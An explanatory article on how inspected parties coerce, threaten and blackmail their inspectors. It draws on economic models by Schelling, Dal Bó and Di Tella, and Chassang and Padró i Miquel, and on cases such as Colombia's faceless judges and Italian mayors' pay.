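# Coercion, threats and blackmail against inspectors by those they inspect

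## What it means for an inspected party to threaten its inspector

Many institutions depend on one party checking another. A vet examines carcasses in a slaughterhouse, an auditor reads a company's accounts, a judge hears the case against a trafficker, and somebody with authority acts on what they find. The inspected party has an interest in the finding and can often influence it by bribing or threatening the inspector.

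Every such arrangement has three roles. The inspector checks the conduct of another party, the inspectee, and reaches a finding that has consequences for the inspectee. The principal is the authority on whose behalf the inspector works. In a meat plant, the food safety agency is the principal, the vet on the line is the inspector and the plant's owner is the inspectee. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) builds its theory on the same three roles, under the names principal, monitor and agent. An inspector does not have to be an official. An employee who reports a superior counts, and so does an AI model that reviews the work of another.

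American law treats bribing a meat inspector and intimidating one as separate crimes. The U.S. Code's *Bribery of or gifts to inspectors or other officers* (2024) covers anyone who gives or offers an inspector money or anything else of value. The Code's *Assaulting, resisting, or impeding certain persons; murder; protection of such persons* (2021) makes it a crime to forcibly intimidate or impede an inspector, punishable by up to three years in prison.

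### Bribes and threats

Suppose the vet finds contaminated carcasses and is about to stop the line. If the owner offers her $1,000 for a clean report, her honesty is enough to protect her, because she can refuse and be no worse off than before. If the owner instead threatens to have her car burned for stopping the line, she may lose the car by refusing, and her honesty does nothing to prevent that.

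In *Plata o Plomo?* (Spanish for "silver or lead?"), Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) trace the distinction between bribes and threats to Jeremy Bentham, who divided the ways of influencing officials into the pleasurable, which he called bribery, and the painful, which he called terrorism. They also argue that threats must be common, because officials often complain of pressure from interest groups. If the groups only offered bribes, which anyone may turn down, nobody would make such complaints or believe them.

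Rafael Di Tella, an economist at Harvard Business School, told ProMarket that the idea for *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) came from watching reformers who took on powerful interests and then suffered personally, through smear campaigns or long litigation. He knew several good people in government who took no money but still could not deliver good regulation, because they had to consider the consequences for themselves and their families. The paper accordingly concludes that honest and able leaders may adopt bad policies.

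Threats also differ from bribes in when the person who makes them has to follow through. The standard account is by the economist Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Someone who makes a promise has to pay when it succeeds, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. An owner who bribes twenty inspectors therefore has to pay all twenty, but if he frightens them into silence instead, he doesn't have to carry out any of his threats. He may have had to spend money on looking dangerous, and he has run some risk of arrest, but he doesn't have to do anything more once the inspectors comply.

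The catch is that he cannot be sure of compliance, and Schelling works out what follows from that. Put into the terms of inspection, the set-up is this. The inspectee gains 1 if the inspector keeps quiet and 0 if she reports. She gets 0 for keeping quiet and 1 for reporting, since she would rather do her job. If he punishes her for reporting, she ends at −X and he ends at −Y, because punishing is costly for him too. He threatens to punish a report with probability π. She will keep quiet if reporting is worth less to her than silence:

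(1 − π) − πX < 0, which means π > 1/(1 + X).

Now let P be the probability that the threat fails whatever its size, perhaps because the message never reached her or because she cannot be moved. The threat is then worth

1 − P − PπY

to the inspectee, and π enters only through the cases of failure. He therefore wants the smallest π that still frightens her. Take X = 4, Y = 6 and P = 0.25. Any chance of punishment above one in five is enough to silence an inspector who can be silenced, and a threat at about that level is worth 0.45 to the owner. A threat of certain punishment would be worth −0.75, less than saying nothing at all. A vague, partial menace can thus be a better tool than a definite one. The numbers also show what stubborn inspectors do for their colleagues: once P passes about 0.45, no threat of any size pays.

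Economists have studied the reverse case more, in which the inspector does the threatening. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) consider enforcement officers who take money to overlook a violation, such as a building inspector who ignores a breach of the code, and officers who extort money by threatening to frame innocent people. *Bribery vs. extortion*, a paper on supervisors who can do both, argues that the two are not equally bad because a bribe falls on an inspectee who has broken the rules, a little like a fine, while extortion falls on one who has behaved well. Henke, Khalil and Lawarree (2022), in *Honest agents in a corrupt equilibrium*, likewise find it optimal to deter extortion and allow bribery.

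When an inspected party threatens an inspector, she faces a penalty for reporting accurately, while the offender pays nothing, not even a bribe. Remedies designed for greedy inspectors therefore work poorly against threats. A bonus for each violation found may tempt a corrupt inspector to invent violations, and it helps a frightened one only if it is worth more than what she stands to lose, such as her car.

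### Threats, coercion, blackmail and retaliation

A threat, in the ordinary sense, is a conditional promise to make the inspector, or someone she cares about, worse off unless she complies. Schelling uses the word more narrowly, for a promise to do something that the threatener would prefer not to do when the time comes. If an owner would appeal against a closure order anyway, and tells the inspector so, Schelling would call that a warning, because he is truthfully telling her what will follow. If he says he will spend more on suing her than the closure would cost him, that is a threat in Schelling's sense. Both put pressure on her, but she can believe the warning as soon as she understands his interests, while she needs some further reason to believe the threat.

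Coercion is the broader term. It means changing someone's decision by threatening or inflicting harm, rather than by persuading, deceiving or paying them. In the encyclopedia article *Coercion*, Kiener reports that most philosophers who write on the subject think a threat counts as coercion only if it succeeds, so a threat the victim defies is only attempted coercion. Others use the word for the technique, whether or not it works.

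Whether a proposal is a threat can depend on what it is compared with. Kiener describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 account, in which a threat proposes to make someone worse off than a baseline. The baseline may be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. The choice matters when the inspected party pays the inspector. For example, a private laboratory might test a plant's meat under a yearly contract, and the plant's owner might hint that he will renew it only if the results are clean. The hint is a threat when compared with the normal course of events, in which he renews every year. Such commercial pressure is easily mistaken for ordinary business, because the owner can say that no laboratory is entitled to his custom and that he was merely making an offer. That defence is weak, since the laboratory is entitled to have its results left out of the decision.

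Blackmail is a threat to reveal damaging information unless the victim meets a demand. It is peculiar because the threatened act may itself be proper. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report a person's crimes to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, and on one influential view the threat is wrong because it ties the report to the demand.

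Retaliation is harm inflicted after the inspector has acted, whether or not anyone threatened it beforehand. Although it cannot undo the finding, it can deter the next inspector. The American statute on meat inspectors covers retaliation because the offence includes acts done "on account of" an inspector's duties as well as acts done while the inspector is performing them.

### Kinds of leverage

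Leverage is whatever gives the inspected party power to hurt the inspector, and violence is its plainest form. The U.S. Food Safety and Inspection Service's (FSIS) *Memorial Site for Jean Hillery and Thomas Quadros* records that two of the agency's compliance officers and a California state investigator were killed in the line of duty on June 21, 2000. According to FSIS's *Remembering Their Sacrifice*, the agency had never imagined such a crime in a plant it inspected, and it later made an agreement with the Federal Protective Service to help keep its staff safe.

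*Plata o Plomo?* puts legal harassment and smears in the media alongside violence as kinds of threat. An owner with a good lawyer can keep an inspector in court for years, and the expense and worry punish her even if she wins. The criminal law is less help against these threats because the American statute applies to someone who "forcibly" intimidates, and that wording doesn't cover a spiteful lawsuit or a planted newspaper story.

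The secrets used to blackmail an inspector need not be scandalous. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) cites work by Leaver on regulated firms that can disclose information harmful to a regulator's job prospects. Across the American states, shorter terms of office for regulators were associated with fewer reviews of electric utilities' returns and higher household electricity prices. This is consistent with a fear of disclosure, because regulators with short terms have to think about their next employer sooner, but short terms could also change their behaviour in other ways.

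Economic dependence gives the inspected party leverage over anyone whose salary, promotion or contract it influences. An employee who reports a superior is usually in this position. An owner can also deny an inspector access to the premises, the records and the staff she wants to question, which can make her job impossible without harming her physically or financially.

### Five conditions

A threat works when five conditions hold: the inspected party can identify the inspector; he has leverage over her; she has discretion and he can see how she uses it; the threat is credible; and she has no safe way to report it. All five are matters of degree, and weakening any one weakens the threat.

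Schelling uses Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure* to illustrate how being identified exposes a person to threats. Angelo holds a prisoner and has no reason to torture him until the prisoner's sister arrives to plead for mercy. By showing who she is and what she cares about, she gives Angelo somebody to threaten. Courts keep some witnesses' names secret for this reason, and Schelling remarks that rotating watchmen and policemen, or pairing them at random, protects them from threats and limits bribes. But Chassang and Padró i Miquel note that an inspectee who cannot find the informant may still punish the whole group, as when officials cut a community off from public services after a complaint.

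Leverage can come from outside the inspection. Schelling constructs two games, neither of which alone gives either player anything to threaten with, and shows that a threat becomes possible when the same two people play both at once. For example, if the plant's owner is also the inspector's landlord, the owner can threaten to end her lease during a dispute over carcasses. As a defence, Schelling suggests giving each matter to a different person, who answers only for that one.

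Threatening an inspector who has no discretion is pointless. Schelling's example is the police officer with numbered, unerasable traffic tickets, who writes down the car's licence number before speaking to the driver. By the time the driver speaks, the officer has no power to give way. Many universities protect their teachers similarly, by forbidding them to change a grade once it is on record. This protection works only if the inspector gives up her discretion before hearing the threat, because giving it up afterwards only guarantees that both sides get hurt.

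Even an inspector with discretion is open to threats only if the inspected party can tell how she used it. Schelling writes that a threat "must be attached to the visible deeds, not invisible ones", which is why the secret ballot protects voters from coercion. The inspected party can sometimes tell without reading her report. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's basic model, he never sees the report but can guess what it said from whether the authorities arrive.

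Credibility is the hardest condition to meet because the inspector can see that the owner has little reason to carry out his threat once she has filed her report. Hurting her will not withdraw the report, and it will cost him money and perhaps send him to prison. He therefore has to commit himself beforehand to following through, and let her see that he has. Schelling describes several ways to do this. The owner can stake his reputation, so that backing down would hurt him more than going ahead. He can give the job to someone who will do it without hesitation, which is why hired thugs are useful. He can begin with small punishments for small acts of defiance, which she will find easier to believe. A threat that would ruin them both still works if she believes it, so he does not need to suffer less than she does.

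Reputation is probably the most important of these for inspections, because the same plant deals with a succession of inspectors. A paper by Dal Bó and colleagues shows that a long-lived party facing a series of short-lived targets can gain from punishing them even when doing so hurts its immediate interests, since later targets then comply in return for less.

The last condition arises because an inspectee has to convey a threat to make it, which gives the inspector evidence against him. Schelling observes that some threats cannot withstand publicity, and that publicity can therefore stop anyone from making them. In the United States, FSIS's *Reporting Assault, Harassment, Interference, Intimidation or Threat* (2005) sets out a procedure and a form for reporting threats. But if the complaint leaks, or the supervisor who reads it is a friend of the owner, the inspector can be punished for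 reporting as well.

### Why silence is hard to read

A successful threat leaves little evidence. The inspector files a clean report, the owner doesn't carry out the threat, and the principal sees the same thing it would see if the plant had no violations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out at the start of their paper that when nobody reports corruption, there may be none, or threats may have silenced the people who know about it.

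They mention eBay, where 99.1% of feedback in one analysis was positive, and blame fear of retaliation for making the ratings uninformative. They may well be right, but the percentage doesn't prove it, because ratings would look much the same if nearly all customers were satisfied.

Direct counts of intimidation have a similar flaw. According to Indie Farmer's *Bullying and intimidation in abattoirs threatens food safety checks* (2017), the records of Britain's Food Standards Agency list 180 incidents against its staff between January 2013 and July 2016. Among them were 106 cases of verbal abuse, 51 of aggressive behaviour, 7 physical assaults and 15 acts of intimidation. The records include only incidents that staff chose to report, and an inspector who gave in to a threat has good reason not to report it, because she would have to admit to a false finding. The 15 acts of intimidation are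 therefore a minimum, and the records don't show how much higher the true number is.

Counts of retaliation also mislead because an inspectee has to punish only the inspectors who defy him. A plant may have a clean record because everyone believes the owner's threats, while three assaults on inspectors at another plant may reflect how unusually stubborn those inspectors were. To get around this problem, Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose garbling, which means deliberately adding randomness to reports or to the response to them, so that the inspectee cannot infer from the outcome what any one person said.

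## Colombia's judges and mayors: bribes backed by violence

In Colombia in the 1980s and 1990s, the threatened inspectors were judges, the inspectees were the people they investigated and tried, and the principal was a state that often could not keep its judges alive. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, judges and other officials who worked against the drug trade often received the message "Plata o plomo?" ("Silver or lead?") during their first week in office. They could take the traffickers' bribe and leave them alone, or refuse it and risk being shot. The method became notorious under Pablo Escobar, who ran the Medellín cartel and made the courts his main target.

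Above all, the traffickers wanted an end to extradition to the United States. Nagle (2000), in *Columbia’s Faceless Justice*, dates their war on the courts to the mid-1980s and describes how dozens of judges and prosecutors who refused bribes were threatened, assaulted or murdered. On August 16, 1989, a superior court judge, Carlos Valencia García, gave a speech implicating Escobar in a recent killing. Gunmen shot him dead moments later, as he stepped into the street. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Faceless' Justice in Drug War Faces Scrutiny in Colombia* reports that 48 judges, prosecutors and lawyers died in such attacks that year. Judicial employees who went on strike in 1989 asked for bulletproof vests, armoured cars and metal detectors rather than better pay.

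Dal Bó and colleagues cite a count in which about 1,600 of the country's 4,500 judges had received death threats, though the judicial employees' association thought the share was closer to half. Groups other than the cartels also made threats. Pahl's (1993) *Concealing Justices or Concealing Injustice?* reports a study by the Andean Commission of Jurists, a human rights group in Bogotá, which collected 515 cases of violence against judges and lawyers between 1979 and 1991. The commission could attribute 240 of them, including 80 to paramilitary groups, 58 to drug traffickers, 48 to soldiers, police and other agents of the state, and 32 to guerrillas. Only 2.1% of the cases ended in a criminal sentence, so attackers ran little risk and further threats were easy to believe.

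Guerrillas later used the same method on mayors, whose decisions, such as awarding contracts, also matter to dangerous people. In June 2002 the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group, demanded that 463 of Colombia's 1,098 mayors resign and threatened them with kidnapping and assassination. Two months later 222 had resigned and two had been murdered. León Valencia, a former guerrilla who had become a political analyst, called it "a tremendously cheap and efficient tactic". More than half of the threatened mayors had held out, at least for a while. But the FARC had forced out almost half of them while killing two, much as one would expect from Schelling's account of threats.

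### A model of bribes and threats

Dal Bó and colleagues built a model of how such offers affect a country's government. It begins before anyone has taken office. Each citizen's ability equals what he or she could earn in private business. People apply for a public post if they expect it to be worth at least that much to them, and the government appoints the most able applicant. A post worth 100 therefore goes to somebody who could earn 100 elsewhere.

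Once the official is in place, a pressure group asks her for a favour, such as an acquittal or a contract. It makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer: a bribe b if she agrees and a punishment t if she refuses. Her wage is w, and agreeing costs her c, which covers the risk of prosecution and any pangs of conscience. She gives in if

w + b − c ≥ w − t, which means b ≥ c − t.

The group has no reason to pay more than it must, so the bribe and the threat together add up to exactly c.

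Suppose the wage is 100 and taking a bribe costs the official 30 in expected penalties. A group that can only bribe has to offer her 30. She ends up with 100 whether she accepts or refuses, so the bribery does not change what the post is worth. If the group can also credibly threaten her with harm equivalent to 25, refusing leaves her with 75. A bribe of 5 is then enough, because 100 + 5 − 30 is also 75. An official who would never take a bribe also ends up with 75, because she refuses and is punished. People who could earn more than 75 elsewhere do not apply, so the ablest applicant is now someone who could earn 75 elsewhere instead of 100.

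Threats also bring in groups that could not have afforded to bribe. In the model, some officials always refuse, either because they are incorruptible or because someone is watching them, and the group has to pay to punish them. Suppose one official in ten refuses and each punishment costs the group 20. With bribes alone, a favour has to be worth at least 30 for the group to buy it. With the threat, the group spends 5 on each of the nine who agree and 20 on punishing the tenth. That is 65 for nine favours, so each favour has to be worth only a little over 7. If half the officials refused, each favour would have to be worth 25.

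The costs in that example are invented, but the paper proves the general result. Where groups can threaten as well as bribe, corruption is more frequent, individual bribes are smaller and officials are less able. Anything that makes violence cheaper strengthens all three effects. Because threatened officials accept smaller bribes, the result may help explain the old economic puzzle of why so little money seems to change hands in politics when the favours at stake are worth so much.

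When bribery becomes cheaper, a group that already threatens officials switches partly from threats to bribes, which makes the post more attractive. But other groups that had stayed out now find it worthwhile to start, and they threaten as well as bribe. If there are enough of them, the ablest candidates leave. The model's remedy is to give officials less to decide. If the favours an official can grant are worth less than the group would have to spend to obtain them, the group leaves her alone and the post regains its full value.

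In an extension of the model, a country can also become stuck with poor officials, because the quality of law enforcement depends on the ability of the previous officials. Poor officials enforce the law badly, so threats become easier to use and able people avoid office, which leaves the next set of officials no better. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that a temporary crackdown might move such a country permanently into a better state.

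The paper illustrates these predictions with cases but doesn't test them. Violent countries often have corrupt governments, but weak courts could cause both the violence and the corruption, even if threats played no part. The model also equates ability with earning power, so it leaves out judges who take dangerous posts out of conviction and would be hard to replace at any salary.

### Immunity from lawsuits

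A pressure group can also punish an official in court. During Argentina's economic collapse in 2002, banks that disliked the central bank's decisions found it easy to sue the officials responsible. Mario Blejer, the central bank's president, publicly asked for legal immunity, partly because he was struggling to attract distinguished professionals to the board. Congress refused, and he resigned.

Immunity blocks both true and false accusations against officials. If groups could only bribe officials, immunity would help the corrupt ones, and the public would have little apparent reason to agree to it. Dal Bó and colleagues show that the public may have a reason when groups can also make threats, depending on how good the courts are. They measure the quality of the courts with a single number, which is both the share of corrupt officials the courts catch and the share of false accusations they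 throw out.

Suppose the same official, with a wage of 100, is offered a bribe of 5 and threatened with false charges that would cost her 25 if the court believed them. If the courts are poor and reach the right verdict only 10% of the time, she can expect to lose 22.5 by refusing the bribe, since the false charges will succeed nine times out of ten. By accepting it she can expect to lose only about 10, a tenth of her wage and bribe. Full immunity removes both losses, and because she gains more from it when she refuses, the group finds it harder to corrupt her. If the courts are right 50% of the time, immunity is worth 12.5 to her if she refuses the bribe and more than 50 if she takes it, so it mainly protects corruption.

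Where the courts are good, immunity may still attract more capable candidates by making the post safer, but it also makes corruption more frequent. In practice it is hard to judge whether a country's courts are good, since corrupt officials have at least as much reason as honest ones to call them unreliable. Immunity also protects officials only from lawsuits, so it would not have protected the judges of Medellín from violence.

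### Does higher pay help?

A higher wage could attract able people to the post again. In the example, a wage of 125 would bring the post's value back to 100. Dal Bó and colleagues doubt this solution, because officials who fear for their lives may need enormous salaries, and it may be cheaper to limit what the threateners can do. In the basic model, the official also receives the same wage whether or not he gives way, so higher pay changes who applies but not how the person in the post responds to threats.

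The earlier paper, *Capture by Threat*, is more favourable to rewarding officials. In its model all politicians are honest and pressure groups can only threaten them, but the threats still block some good policies. Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public should raise the cost of exerting pressure and also give those in power rents, meaning rewards beyond what the job would otherwise require. This makes sense if a leader will put up with more harassment to keep a more valuable office. They use the same reasoning to explain why political parties exist and why voters may sensibly ignore bad press about a politician's private life. In practice, parties do not always offer much protection, and Di Tella told ProMarket that they often left the reformers he had observed to face later attacks alone.

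*Plata y Plomo* ("silver and lead"; Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) uses an Italian law to test what better pay does when criminals are the pressure group. The law sets the pay of mayors and their cabinets by the town's population at the last census. At 5,000 residents, a mayor's monthly pay rises from €1,953 to €2,511, or 28.6%, and a cabinet member's from about €391 to €1,256, or 221%. The paper compares towns just above and just below that line, a method called regression discontinuity design. These towns should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden jump in attacks at the line probably comes from the pay.

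Mayors and cabinet members in towns just above 5,000 residents were 6.3 percentage points more likely to be attacked than those in towns just below, a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. The American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026) reports these figures from the published version of the study, which draws on 2,464 criminal attacks against officials between 2014 and 2020. The working paper finds no such jump for town councillors, whose pay does not change at 5,000 residents.

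The likely reason is that the better-paid officials were refusing to cooperate. Pulejo and Querubín examined more than half a million public contracts. Italian law requires closer monitoring and more competition for contracts above certain values, so a town that wants to favour one firm can price the job just below the limit. Towns with better-paid cabinets did this less. They also invited more firms to bid, and their winning bidders subcontracted less of the work. In Italy, subcontracting is often how the parties to a corrupt deal pay each other. The differences were largest in public works, where criminal firms mostly operate.

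The raise did not seem to attract a different sort of person. Mayors on the two sides of the line were similar on sixteen characteristics, and when the researchers followed the same mayors over time, contracting improved only after their pay went up. The prospect of re-election did not explain the improvement either, since mayors barred from another term behaved like those who could run again. Many Italian bribes are small, typically €2,000 to €3,000, and a mayor's raise is almost €6,700 a year before tax, so the raise plausibly made such bribes less tempting.

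This contradicts the basic model, in which pay changes who applies but not how the incumbent behaves. The model can account for it if a better-paid official has more to lose by taking a bribe, or needs the money less, so that c rises with the wage. If c rises from 30 to 40, the group has to add 10 in bribes and threats combined, and in the model it uses more of both. More officials may also refuse, and the group has to punish those who do.

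Some doubts remain about the Italian numbers. The attacks come from news reports gathered by Avviso Pubblico, an anti-corruption organisation, and these leave out officials who give in quietly. Other rules also change at 5,000 residents, including one that gives larger towns more experienced auditors. That rule came into force at different times in different places, which allowed Pulejo and Querubín to test its effect, and they concluded that it was unlikely to explain the attacks. If they are right, Dal Bó and Di Tella were correct that rewarding officials improves their decisions, but it also put the officials in more danger. A government that raises officials' salaries in a place with organised crime should probably pay for their protection at the same time.

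### Faceless judges

Colombia tried to protect its judges by keeping their identities secret. This was aimed at the first of the five conditions for a threat to work, that the inspected party can identify the inspector. The country had set up special courts for drug and terrorism cases in the 1980s. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Third Report on the Human Rights Situation in Colombia* (1999), emergency decrees of 1990 and 1991 allowed these courts to conceal the identities of judges, prosecutors and witnesses. Colombians called the judges *jueces sin rostro*, or faceless judges.

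A faceless judge questioned defendants from behind one-way glass, through a device that distorted the voice. Rulings carried a number instead of the judge's name. Under the rule quoted in *Sentencia C-053/93* (1993), a decision of Colombia's constitutional court, the judge signed the original, but the court kept it somewhere secure and put an unsigned certified copy in the case file. Witnesses gave fingerprints instead of signatures. According to the Associated Press' *Colombian Judges Fear Vendettas* (1999), some trials took place entirely on paper, and neither defendants nor their lawyers ever entered the judges' offices, which had no nameplates. The judges also had guards, and one judge told the news agency that 18 bodyguards had protected him in the early 1990s.

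Pahl reports that threats against judges fell by 80% and that the conviction rate rose from roughly 10% in the ordinary courts to 70% in the secret ones, but neither result is as good as it looks. The 80% figure comes from the Andean Commission's study, which covered cases only up to 1991, so it can reflect little experience of the new secrecy. Pahl also points out that any court can raise its conviction rate by taking away defendants' rights. The Inter-American Commission cites another study, which found that the secret courts reached a final decision in only 8% of the proceedings they began. The 70% and 8% figures could both be true if the courts completed few cases but convicted most of the defendants in those they did complete.

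Violence against judges did decline in the early 1990s, but several other changes at about the same time may help explain it. Escobar died in 1993, and Carlos Rodríguez Mejía, a human rights lawyer, told the Christian Science Monitor that this explained the drop in murders. Pahl gives equal weight to the inclusion of left-wing groups in the new constitutional order and to a ban on extraditing Colombians. Traffickers had attacked the courts to stop extradition, so the ban gave them less reason to continue. Violence may therefore have declined partly because the threats had worked.

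The secrecy also failed at times. Colombia's chief prosecutor, Alfonso Gómez, said in 1999 that no faceless judge had been murdered since 1991. Pahl, however, cites a Colombian newspaper's report that gunmen in Medellín killed one outside her home, along with three bodyguards, on September 19, 1992. Another, known as Judge No. 103, fled the country in August 1991 after trying to investigate a massacre of farmers. Her father and the judge who took over the case were then murdered. Rodríguez said that everyone knew who the judges were. Ernesto Carrazco, who headed the country's public prosecutors, said that anonymity made judges much harder to reach but did not fully protect them. The evidence seems to support no stronger claim for the system than his. Cumaraswamy (1998), in *Report on the mission of the Special Rapporteur to Colombia*, written for the United Nations after a visit in 1996,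 found no reliable information on the outcomes of the special courts' cases, and therefore no way to assess the courts' effect.

Anonymity also did nothing to prevent bribery. In the mid-1990s a faceless judge in Cali sentenced the leaders of the city's cartel, the brothers Miguel and Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela, to only 10 and 12 years in prison. Many people suspected that the cartel had bribed or frightened the judge. Nobody outside the court could examine his record or bank account, because they didn't know who he was. Cumaraswamy points out that it is hard to tell whether an anonymous judge had improper motives.

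Defendants who did not know the judge's identity could not object that the judge was unqualified or related to the victim. On this ground the Inter-American Commission held that faceless courts could not guarantee a competent and impartial hearing. Secret witnesses made things worse, because a defence lawyer can't usefully question someone without knowing who he is or how he got his information. In one case prosecutors presented a single witness under several code names, so that other people seemed to corroborate his account, and used this "cloned" testimony to jail César Carrillo, a former leader of the oil workers' union. The army paid some witnesses according to the number of convictions they helped to obtain.

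These abuses came mostly from hiding the witnesses, and a country could in principle hide only its judges. But the special courts also tried many cases unlike those that had justified them. Carrazco, who supported the system, thought about 80% of its cases did not need anonymous judges and witnesses. A study by the National University of Colombia found that a quarter of the defendants were peasants and 18% were street traders. Unlike a cartel leader, a peasant had no means of finding out who was trying him. Cumaraswamy heard of a person charged with terrorism for blocking traffic.

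The system was meant to be temporary. It was first due to expire in 2002, but a 1996 law brought the date forward to June 30, 1999. As that date approached, the United Nations and human rights groups pressed for abolition, while the government argued that ordinary procedures could not cope with the violence. The New York Times' *Secretive Colombian Courts Survive Protests Over Rights* (1999) reports that a law kept the special courts for another eight years but ended the anonymity of their judges. Some prosecutors and witnesses could still conceal their names. The justice minister, Parmenio Cuéllar, who wanted the courts abolished, resigned in protest.

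The change left 57 judges working in public among people they had convicted anonymously. The authorities did not plan to reveal who had decided which case, but the judges expected criminals to find out. The judge who once had 18 bodyguards now had one. He was less afraid of the cartel leaders than of the young hired killers he had sent to prison, who he said had nothing to lose. The International Commission of Jurists' *Colombia* (2001) records that the judiciary's security fund set up a protection programme for the former faceless judges, although the government was due to close the fund soon. On August 20, 1999, seven weeks after the new courts opened, a judge from the old system received telephone threats in Bogotá.

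## Whistleblowers and factory workers: reporting under threat of retaliation

Secrecy protects an employee who reports her boss even less than it protected Colombia's judges. If only two people knew about the false invoices and auditors turn up a week later, the boss can work out who told them. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel asked how an organisation should respond to accusations when the accused can draw this inference and punish people based on it.

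### How acting on accusations helps the accused

Suppose a company has a depot manager who may be padding invoices, an accounts clerk who would know, and a head office that can send in auditors. Head office is the principal, the manager is the inspectee and the clerk is the inspector.

In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, the three move in a fixed order. Head office first commits to how often it will audit after an accusation and how often it will audit without one. The manager then decides whether to cheat and tells the clerk how harshly he will punish her if auditors come. She sees whether he cheats and sends her report, which may be false. Finally, head office audits at the rate it announced, and the manager carries out his threat if auditors come. The model assumes that he keeps his word, perhaps to protect his reputation, and leaves out the bribes that Colombia's traffickers combined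 with their threats.

Suppose a manager gains 10 by cheating, loses 20 if he is audited after cheating, and loses 30 if he carries out retaliation harsh enough to silence the clerk. An honest manager gets 0 whether or not he is audited. The obvious policy, auditing after every accusation and never otherwise, fails because the manager can promise to ruin the clerk if auditors ever appear. They appear only if she accuses him, so she keeps quiet, and he keeps the full 10 without ever having to retaliate. If the clerk always told the truth, the same policy would work: cheating would leave the manager with 10 − 20 = −10, so he would stay honest and head office would never have to audit anyone.

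Now suppose head office audits 75% of the time after an accusation and 25% of the time without one. Auditors may come even though the clerk has kept quiet, and the manager, who can't see her report, has committed himself to punishing her if they do. Cheating and silencing her is now worth

10 − 0.25 × (20 + 30) = −2.5

to him, and cheating while letting her report is worth

10 − 0.75 × 20 = −5.

Honesty, at 0, beats both.

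Random audits also make the clerk harder to frighten, because keeping quiet no longer keeps her safe. If catching a guilty manager is worth 4 to her when she reported him and 1 when she covered for him, a punishment that hurts her by 4 is enough to silence her under the first policy, but it has to hurt her by 5.5 under the second. For simplicity, the example fixes the manager's loss from retaliating at 30, but in the model he loses more when he retaliates more harshly.

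The drawback of the second policy is that head office audits a quarter of the honest managers, though nobody has accused them. With these numbers it could lower that rate to 20%, at which a manager who cheats and silences the clerk gains exactly 0. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's formula for the cheapest policy combines this with an audit after only 50% of accusations, the lowest rate at which a manager gains nothing by cheating and letting the clerk report. Ignoring half of all accusations helps because the clerk becomes harder to silence as the two rates move closer together. With a 20% rate for the unaccused, silencing her takes a punishment of 4.75 if head office follows up every accusation, and 6 if it follows up half. An organisation might still follow up all of them, because otherwise people may suspect it of shielding the guilty.

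A needless audit also hurts an honest manager in practice. If it lowered his payoff by more than 10, the 25% rate would put his expected payoff below −2.5, and he would do better to cheat and silence the clerk. Random intervention therefore suits routine audits much better than arrests.

Adding more witnesses does not replace random audits. In a version of the model with several witnesses, a manager who is never audited at random can threaten them all at once, and again he loses nothing by doing so.

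Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer one real example, from Britain. Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which investigated the accounts of public companies, acted only on complaints. It then began to examine between 180 and 270 companies a year, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to about 50. A company's own auditor is best placed to complain about its accounts, and under the old policy the company would have known whom to blame. The rise fits the theory, but Chassang and Padró i Miquel call it only an anecdote because accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time.

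### Malicious accusers

A clerk who wants the manager's job may accuse him when he has done nothing wrong, and random audits hide her report just as they hide an honest clerk's. Chassang and Padró i Miquel allow for such people by letting some inspectors gain from an intervention against an innocent inspectee. An honest manager may then also use threats to prevent false accusations, and complaints can outnumber cases of misconduct.

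A fall in complaints can also mislead. In one hypothetical population, a new policy with more audits cuts complaints from 70% of cases to 30%, while misconduct rises from zero to 30%. In most cases, a malicious clerk was accusing an honest manager, and the new policy ends the false accusations. In the rest, audits are such a burden on honest managers that the additional ones drive them to cheat. Head office would see complaints fall by more than half and probably conclude that the policy had worked.

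### Estimating hidden misconduct

A complaint rate above zero is as hard to interpret as a rate of zero. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, whatever the rate, any share of inspectees from none to all could be guilty. They get around this by comparing two policies that differ only in scale. For example, head office might audit at rates of 30% and 10% in one group of depots, and at 60% and 20% in another.

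Doubling both rates doubles everything the clerk weighs on both sides of her decision, so a given threat affects her as before. It also doubles what the manager can expect to lose from audits and from carrying out his threats. Only his gain from cheating stays the same, so some managers will stop cheating and none will start. Complaints about any manager whose conduct doesn't change will also stay the same.

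Any difference in complaints must therefore come from managers who have stopped cheating. If complaints fall from 15% of depots to 9%, at least 6% of managers have stopped, so at least 6% were cheating under the old policy. A rise of six points would imply the same, because a manager who has become honest may no longer find it worthwhile to silence a malicious clerk. The bound holds however many malicious accusers there are, but it can be far too low. If threats silence every clerk under both policies, complaints don't change and the bound is zero. The paper therefore recommends that the principal first bring the two rates close enough together for people to complain, and then raise both in proportion until complaints fall to an acceptable level.

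The method takes time because complaints won't change until managers have adjusted to the new rates. Two other experiments give quicker answers. In the first, head office raises only the audit rate for managers who haven't been accused. This gives frightened clerks more cover, and if no accusers are malicious, any immediate rise in complaints is a lower bound on the misconduct that had gone unreported. In the second, head office raises only the audit rate for managers who have been accused, which gives clerks who were silent out of fear even more reason to stay silent. As long as investigations don't leak what a clerk said, any new complaints must then come from people who want an innocent manager audited.

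### Garbling the answers

A principal that promises random interventions will be tempted to skip them, since nobody has accused the people concerned. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest randomizing how complaints are recorded instead. The reporting system changes some "no" answers to "yes" at random, and the principal investigates every "yes". It can't tell which answers were changed, so it can't skip those investigations.

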